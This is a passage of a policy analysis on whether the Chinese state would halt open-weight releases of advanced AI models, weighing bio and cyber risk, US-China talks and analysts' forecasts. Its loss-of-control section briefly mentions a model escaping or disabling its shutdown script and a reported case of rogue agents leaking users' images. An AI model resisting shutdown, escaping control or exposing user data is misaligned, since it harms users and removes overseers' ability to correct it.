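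The main argument against a halt is that developers can reduce the danger in other ways. Webster mentions removing key information from the training data and training the model to refuse. Retraining can undo the refusals more easily than it can restore the missing knowledge. Removing the data also does the developer little harm, because most customers want help with code, documents and research unrelated to pathogens. If officials saw the problem early, they would probably order this kind of change and allow the release of the modified model. A halt would be more likely if the developer had already finished the model and could not remove the dangerous ability without making the model much worse at ordinary biology.

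### Loss of control

Xi, MOFCOM and China's standards committee have all publicly warned about losing control of AI. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the state broadcaster's commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, said that China and the United States both needed to know immediately if a model escaped. A model that escapes or disables its own shutdown script would have no obvious value to anyone in the Chinese government, whereas a hacking tool might interest the intelligence services.

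Officials may nevertheless feel they can wait. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably run into such trouble first, because their models are more advanced. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release or allow it with specific changes. In September 2026 Fortune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. DeepSeek and Moonshot published new weights in the following two months, so the incident evidently didn't lead to a general halt. But the harm was small, and officials could easily have blamed the way an American company ran its agents.

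The advantage of being second shrinks as Chinese models catch up. It also depends on American companies publishing what goes wrong, because Chinese officials would learn little from a dangerous model that an American company tested in private and never released.

Withholding the weights is only a partial remedy, because a model could escape from the developer's computers before release. To guard against that, officials would also need to limit how the company ran the model internally.

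### Losing a strategic lead

Beijing might also withhold a highly capable model, even if it wasn't dangerous, to protect Chinese developers and the state from foreign competitors. The July talks covered China's most advanced models, and Chen Bing's strictest category covers technology important to national security, whether or not it could cause an accident.

For now, the argument against such a halt is strong. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them, and the United States, which has that power, already has better models. The second reason would no longer hold if a Chinese company took the lead. American companies could then download the best model in the world and run it on far more chips than its developer had.

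Beijing's behaviour towards TikTok's algorithm and Manus shows how readily it will act to keep valuable technology. If a breakthrough put a Chinese model clearly ahead, Beijing might therefore halt its release sooner than it would over many safety concerns. But officials acting to protect that lead might pay little attention to a less advanced model that was much more useful to criminals.

### Foreign pressure

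American officials tried threats in July 2026. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of secretly training on the output of American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and a place on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, would be "on the table", according to Lawfare. The administration was also reportedly considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, another Lawfare article reported.

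Beijing responded to the American threats by vowing to retaliate, according to Semafor, and Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. The threats concerned copying and competition more than safety, so stopping Moonshot would have looked like admitting that the accusation was true. Xi had also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI in his speech, which Sheehan reads as criticism of the United States. Giving way to an American national security argument ten days after that speech would have been awkward.

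A private bargain would be easier. Beijing could negotiate as it has over rare earths, perhaps delaying certain models in return for chips. It might also listen more carefully to the countries it is trying to win over. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack hospitals in Indonesia and Brazil, complaints from those governments would damage the reputation that open weights are supposed to build, and Chinese officials couldn't dismiss the complaints as an attempt to hold China back.

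### The channel between Washington and Beijing

President Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The plan most relevant to open weights came from Bessent, who spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. An open-weight release makes a model available to every non-state actor who wants it, so a serious protocol would have to address such releases.

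The agreement that followed was narrower. At their Washington summit in late September, the two leaders set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are nearly identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither description mentions open weights or gives one country a say over the other's releases. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.

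The same article reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice in November on testing advanced models before release. This could help Chinese officials decide which tests to demand, but it wouldn't oblige them to block the release of a model that failed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's post listed similar unanswered questions, including which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if one side failed to report. It isn't clear, for instance, whether discovering weaknesses in encryption would count as an incident.

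Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement doesn't affect the publication of weights. A few days later, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for Caixin, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks much closer to the question of open weights.

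Even without such an agreement, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing that a hosted model was dangerous before its developer uploaded the weights. But to confirm the warning, a Chinese laboratory would need to know about software flaws that American agencies might not want to reveal. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see cybersecurity as a shared vulnerability on which the two countries could cooperate, but that mistrust and competition remain obstacles. An American request to delay a popular Chinese model would severely test trust between the two countries.

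### Evidence before a release and incidents after it

Test results can be available while the developer still has the only copies of the weights, but the developer can dispute the results. An attack that closes hospitals is much harder to dismiss, but criminals generally can't use the weights until the developer has published them, and by then it is too late to stop the release.

Suppose a gang uses an open Chinese model to disable the payment systems of several Chinese cities in March 2027. Police first treat it as an ordinary ransomware attack, because the gang ran the model on rented servers and the developer has no record of it. In April they seize one of the servers and find the model's weights. Officials now have the kind of evidence that could change policy, and order the developer to withhold its next model. The gang and everyone else who downloaded the old model still have it. Other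 groups can train it further, and the order doesn't cover equally capable rival models.

Stopping the next model would limit the damage if it were much more dangerous than the model already released, but would do less good if the released model could already carry out most attacks by itself. Officials might also respond to an attack by improving network security or requiring tests, and allow the next release once the developer had made some changes.

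An incident could stop the release of the model that caused it if it happened before the weights were uploaded, for example if a hosted model attacked an outside system or a customer used it to plan a serious crime. The developer would have logs showing what happened and could switch the service off the same day. A long period of hosted access therefore gives the state a chance to learn from a real incident while the weights are still private. But a criminal who knows that the company keeps logs and will release the weights in twelve days has good reason to wait for the release.

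## How do analysts forecast what Beijing would do?

Few analysts of Chinese AI expect Beijing either to ban all open-weight releases or to leave the strongest models unrestricted permanently. They disagree about what would make officials intervene and whether officials would learn of a danger in time. Most of the detailed forecasts date from July and August 2026, when Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3 and MOFCOM was discussing export limits with companies but had not yet published its draft.

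### Closing the best models as they near the frontier

On 8 July 2026, Shen quoted Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, as saying that China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find open models too dangerous to release once they carry risks like those of Claude Mythos. Witzke did not say when this might happen.

*Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published later that month in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's magazine, The Strategist, made a somewhat firmer forecast. It predicted that Chinese companies would keep sharing many models and tools but would be less willing to share the weights of a frontier model "of unprecedented power". Tang Jie, a co-founder of the leading open-weight developer Z.ai, had written in the *People's Daily* in 2025 that the industry should use open and closed source as "two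 legs".

Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, gave perhaps the best reason to expect Beijing to keep a dangerous model closed in its *China's Mythos Moment*. He argued that the benefits of publishing a powerful model, mostly good publicity and some harm to American AI companies, are spread across many groups, while the harm falls on the security services, which don't want to give everyone a hacking tool. A group that stands to lose a lot usually lobbies harder than groups that each stand to gain a little. Schneider also doubted that Xi would give up a powerful cyberweapon for a better image abroad.

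His colleague Irene Zhang thought the first Chinese model to match Mythos would most likely stay secret, inside laboratories and ministries. China kept its nuclear weapons and satellite programme secret for years, and she argued that a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Outsiders aren't even sure how much computing power China has. She thought the difficulty would be staffing a secret project, because China has few star researchers and many of them have lived abroad, which may make the security services wary of them.

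This would require officials to take charge before the company announced its model. Chinese start-ups tend to announce early because they need customers and investors.

### Keeping openness but gating the strongest releases

According to The Strategist, Matt Sheehan has argued that the Party gains too many political advantages from open source to give it up. But Beijing could keep most of those advantages if it controlled only the most capable releases.

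On a Trivium China podcast in July, Kendra Schaefer guessed that Beijing would let the public use a new model online at once but require the developer to pass a strict security assessment or get a licence before publishing the weights. She reasoned that Chinese technology regulators almost always look for a compromise when their aims conflict. She had no doubt that Beijing wanted more control over the pace of releases, and was unsure only about the method.

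On 13 August, Cheung and Wang predicted "tiered governance", with stricter rules for more capable models, mainly because Chinese legal scholars such as Chen Bing had proposed it. They also noted that Yuyuan Tantian had explained the idea to a general audience in late July, which suggests it had some official support. They acknowledged that it was not yet in any legislation.

MOFCOM's October draft confirms part of this, since it uses the export catalogue, one of two lists that Schaefer had said the ministry might use. But the proposed automatic licence for open-source releases has no published safety test or waiting period, so most of the control on releases that Schaefer, Cheung and Wang expected is still missing.

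In her Straits Times column of 23 October, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concluded from the draft that Beijing wasn't shutting off the outflow of open models now but was making clear that it could. In July, Gradient Flow also didn't expect Chinese open models to disappear, but it recommended that businesses have a backup supplier in case future weights arrived late or not at all.

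### Waiting for an incident

Webster argued on 17 August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against security. He expected officials to curb open releases only when risks "that cannot be mitigated" outweighed the gains to China's economy and reputation. He thought officials could wait while American developers were ahead.

He thought a laboratory demonstration might be enough to change leaders' minds. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom he cites, put more weight on real events and suggested that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop open releases of the most advanced models but allow others. Schaefer feared a harsher reaction, in which a serious breach would frighten both China and the United States into requiring government approval for each release.

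*Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 31 July 2026) predicted that Chinese regulators would "eventually rein in" very capable open models, because hacking with them would embarrass the Party. Uren thought both governments might stop tolerating public hacking tools within months, because an American and British evaluation had put Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier.

October 2026, a bad month for software security, offers a weak test of this view. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reported that the month had become known as "Black October" because of the large number of critical vulnerability disclosures. On October 30 he published an article asking whether he had been wrong about open models and cyber risks. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within days. The test is weak because disclosures are much less alarming than attacks, and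 no public evidence tied a disaster in China to a Chinese model.

### Learning too late

No prominent analyst seems to predict late discovery as the main outcome, but several have warned of it. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS dated 26 July 2026, pointed out that officials may misjudge a model if nobody can measure dangerous capabilities reliably. If they set the threshold wrong, an open model that passes will spread worldwide.

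Aqib, a member of the ChinaTalk team, said the Chinese government did not seem to monitor releases for hacking or biological capabilities. His colleague Lily worried that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also had a stake in the AI race. But Aqib added that developers talk to regulators regularly and would probably seek informal approval for an alarming model, for fear of a crackdown if they released it too hastily.

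Schaefer thought that ignorance could instead make officials block too much. MOFCOM, she said, "doesn't know anything about safe AI" and would have to rely on somebody else's tests. She recalled that regulators had once been told to let companies export only safe data, without being told what safe data was. They stopped approving applications because no official wanted to be responsible for approving a security risk, and the backlog lasted about two and a half years.

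Both warnings could be right, depending on what happens if officials do nothing. Uncertain officials will let dangerous models through if companies can publish without an answer, but will hold up harmless ones if companies need their approval.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Analysts who disagree about Beijing often rely on the same speech. Schaefer noted that Xi had put openness first among his proposals at the World AI Conference, and that such lists often run in order of priority. She concluded that China did not intend to retreat from open source. Schneider suspected that the speech was mainly meant to please foreigners, like Xi's 2017 speech at the World Economic Forum, which preceded a campaign of economic pressure on other countries.

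An article in The Strategist traces Xi's slogan, "open source and openness", to 2017, before today's language models. State media have applied it to cloud computing, data sets and chip designs as well as models. Beijing could therefore keep to the slogan while withholding the weights of its best models. Official texts are good evidence of the leadership's aims, but they rarely show which aim it would sacrifice.

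Interviews can reveal motives that official texts leave out. Webster drew on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. Moonshot technicians told a Strategist contributor visiting China in May that their research team favoured openness, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. Their account is useful evidence about what companies may do on their own, but much weaker evidence about the Party leadership, whose plans an engineer is unlikely to know.

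Analysts have a lot of choice in which past cases they use. Schaefer thought of rare-earth licences and expected delays. Zhang thought of nuclear weapons and expected secrecy. Schneider thought of the crackdown on internet companies, from which he believed Xi had learned that the state can't replace private innovators, so he considered nationalisation unlikely. Each comparison is reasonable, but the choice of comparison largely determines the forecast.

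Scenario exercises describe a possible future step by step so that readers can see where events might go differently. The best-known is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, the Chinese leadership begins to combine the leading companies' research in mid-2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were in fact still competing with one another in December 2026.

### ChinaTalk's odds

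ChinaTalk's exercise deals more directly with open weights. In July 2026, its team wrote three stories about what might happen if Z.ai built a model, GLM 6, that matched Mythos.

In the first story, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours. Security experts discover a few days later how well the model can hack, and Beijing tolerates it but examines every later model before release. In the second, ministries and large state companies get the model first and use the time to fix their own systems and look for ways into other countries' systems. Officials keep evaluating the model because nobody wants to take the blame for approving it. Eventually Z.ai releases a weakened open version and sells access to the full one. In the third story, the state keeps the full model and the public gets a version with weaker hacking ability.

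Four members of the team then gave their odds.

| Forecaster | Release with little intervention | Staged access, ministries first | Kept inside the state and the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

On average, the four analysts gave about a two-thirds chance that the full weights would not go straight to the public. That is higher than the chance of a state halt because it also includes the staged scenario, in which Z.ai chooses for commercial reasons to sell access instead of publishing everything. The four are colleagues who had debated the question together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four strangers would be.

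The release of a real Z.ai model came close to testing these odds a few weeks later. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, and Z.ai published its weights with no sign that ministries had received the model first. If GLM-5.3 counts as a Chinese Mythos, the first story came true and Aqib's forecast was the best of the four. Schneider could reply that nearly matching Mythos Preview on one test doesn't make GLM-5.3 its equal. ChinaTalk hadn't specified which test a model would have to pass, so the question can't be settled.

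### What forecasting platforms have asked

Forecasting platforms can reduce such disputes by fixing the exact question and its deadline in advance. None appears to have a question on whether Beijing will halt an open-weight release. The nearest ones deal with related matters:

- Metaculus, where volunteers' forecasts are combined, asked whether the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. In June 2026 the estimate was 9%, from 49 forecasters.
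- Polymarket, where people bet money, asked whether the American government would act to ban public access to an open-source model by 31 December 2026, according to Orrery.
- Sentinel, a group of forecasters who follow large-scale risks, asked in April 2026 when an open-source model would reach Mythos's level. The average answer was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028.

The Metaculus estimate is weak evidence about whether Beijing would halt a release, because Beijing could stop a Chinese company's release without consulting Washington. Polymarket's wording covers laws, executive orders, export controls and other formal action. A Chinese version would need different wording, since officials might halt a release with a private phone call that bettors never learn about.

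Sentinel's forecast helps estimate when Beijing might face the decision. The group later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Fable by March 2027, defined as a score of at least 160 on an index that combines many benchmarks. This later forecast differs from the first because it doesn't require open weights and it measures general ability, whereas people worry about Mythos mostly because of its hacking ability.

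### How earlier predictions turned out

Predictions that China would stop publishing its best models began soon after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. The clearest came from Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who has since advised the White House and joined OpenAI. By March 2025 he had written that he expected DeepSeek to keep open-sourcing its frontier models for only another "12 months, max".

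Manifold's play-money question *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?* was meant to test Ball's prediction. It would resolve YES if DeepSeek released its best model after 23 March 2025 and published the weights within three months. But the window opened immediately, so a release well before the end of Ball's one-year period could count. The question resolved YES in June, apparently because of a May update to DeepSeek's reasoning model. Its creator admitted an "off by one" error and opened a new question with dates one year later.

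Ball's forecast was nonetheless wrong. DeepSeek was still publishing weights in October 2026, about seven months after his deadline. Cheung and Wang report that in July 2026 Ball was surprised that Beijing still allowed a company to release the weights of a model as capable as Kimi K3. He deserves credit for naming a date, because a forecast that Beijing will act "eventually" can't be proven wrong.

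Past releases give a rough check on how likely a halt has been. Chinese developers have published at least ten major models since January 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update, V3.2, V4 and V4.1-Flash; GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3; Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro; and Qwen3.8-Max. If officials had had an independent 20% chance of halting each one, the chance of all ten coming out would have been about 11%. With a 10% chance of halting each, it would have been about 35%.

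So Beijing has probably not been close to stopping most releases. But the count leaves out any model that officials privately stopped, and the ten models are weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a future one with much more dangerous abilities.

Predictions that companies would stop releasing model weights for their own reasons have been more accurate. ChinaTalk concluded in April 2026 that Chinese developers couldn't afford to keep training expensive models and giving them away, according to The Strategist. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert similarly expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money as early as that year, with effects on their models three to nine months later, according to a summary by 4o4 AI.

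Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 closed. Two days after Xi's speech, it promised to release the weights of Qwen 3.8, but it then kept Qwen4-Max closed. An article in The Strategist attributes the brief return to openness to the speech. If that is right, the state's most visible influence on Alibaba in 2026 was to encourage it to publish weights. Commercial pressure hasn't yet led the other leading developers to close their models, though, and DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in December.

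Webster thinks these forecasts may rest on a bad question. Analysts who keep asking why Beijing hasn't yet cracked down may be assuming that it thinks about AI as they do. He recalls a professor who compared American scholars' long wait for China to become democratic to waiting for Godot, the character who never arrives in Samuel Beckett's play.

### A worked illustration

To halt a release, officials must learn that the model is dangerous, judge the risk unacceptable, and act before the upload. The probability of a halt is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, provided that each one assumes the earlier steps have happened.

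The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Situation | Officials know | They judge the risk unacceptable | They act in time | Timely halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Officials receive good test results before most releases | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| A serious incident has changed officials' minds | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
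| The company uploads the weights on launch day | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

With the starting figures, a halt is unlikely even though no single step looks very unlikely. An analyst who is certain Beijing would object to a dangerous model should still put the chance of a halt at only 48%, because officials might not know about the model or might act too late.

In practice, the steps affect one another. Better testing would probably raise the third figure as well as the first, because officials who learn of a danger early have more time to act. It might also make them less worried, if the tests showed that a frightening model was hard to misuse.

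The company may also withhold the weights before any official gets involved. Suppose it does so in 20% of cases, and the starting figures, which give a 24% chance of a state halt, apply to the other 80%. The chance that the weights stay private is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.24, or about 39%, with state halts accounting for about 19 percentage points of that.

Even 0.39 may be too high. If cautious companies withhold their dangerous models, the remaining models are more likely to come from companies that test little and tell officials nothing. If officials knew about only 40% of these remaining models, the chance of a halt among them would fall to 0.16, and the total to about 0.33.

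### Where forecasters disagree, and what to watch

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same policy. If Moonshot had to wait six months before publishing its next flagship's weights, Schaefer could call the delay the lag she predicted, while a business that had planned to use the model might say China had closed it. The export draft also fits two descriptions. In October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote that it signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open weights. Thorbecke stressed in a column that nothing was closing yet.

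The more important dispute is whether officials would act on a model's abilities alone. Witzke thinks they might, but Webster expects them to hold back as long as they can reduce the risk in other ways. Analysts also disagree about how much the state knows. Zhang's secret model requires officials to follow the laboratories closely, but Aqib saw little sign of such monitoring in hacking or biology.

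Future releases should help to decide between these views.

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing closes the best models | Several developers cancel promised flagship weights at about the same time | A Chinese model that leads the world comes out with open weights |
| Beijing gates the strongest releases | Final export rules require safety tests or a waiting period | Officials grant automatic licences at once, whatever the model can do |
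| Beijing waits for an incident | New limits follow soon after an attack traced to a Chinese model | Officials stop a model because of test results alone |
| Beijing learns too late | Officials order a developer to delete weights that people have already downloaded | Officials stop a model before outsiders know that it is dangerous |

Gradient Flow expected the earliest real signal to come from how the major developers release their next models, and thought a dramatic ban less likely. GLM-5.4 is already worth watching because Z.ai has not said when it will publish the weights. A long delay by Z.ai alone could have commercial reasons. If Moonshot and DeepSeek also delayed their weights for similar periods, a state instruction would become a much more likely explanation.

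Schaefer gave a reason not to rely too heavily on any of these forecasts. She recalled that analysts had paid a lot of attention to a race between China and the United States over 5G mobile networks, but students she spoke to recently had never heard of it. She suggested that within a year or two, most businesses might be content to use the same model for several years. Customers would then hardly notice if a regulator took six months to approve a set of weights, and Beijing would lose much less by making developers wait.
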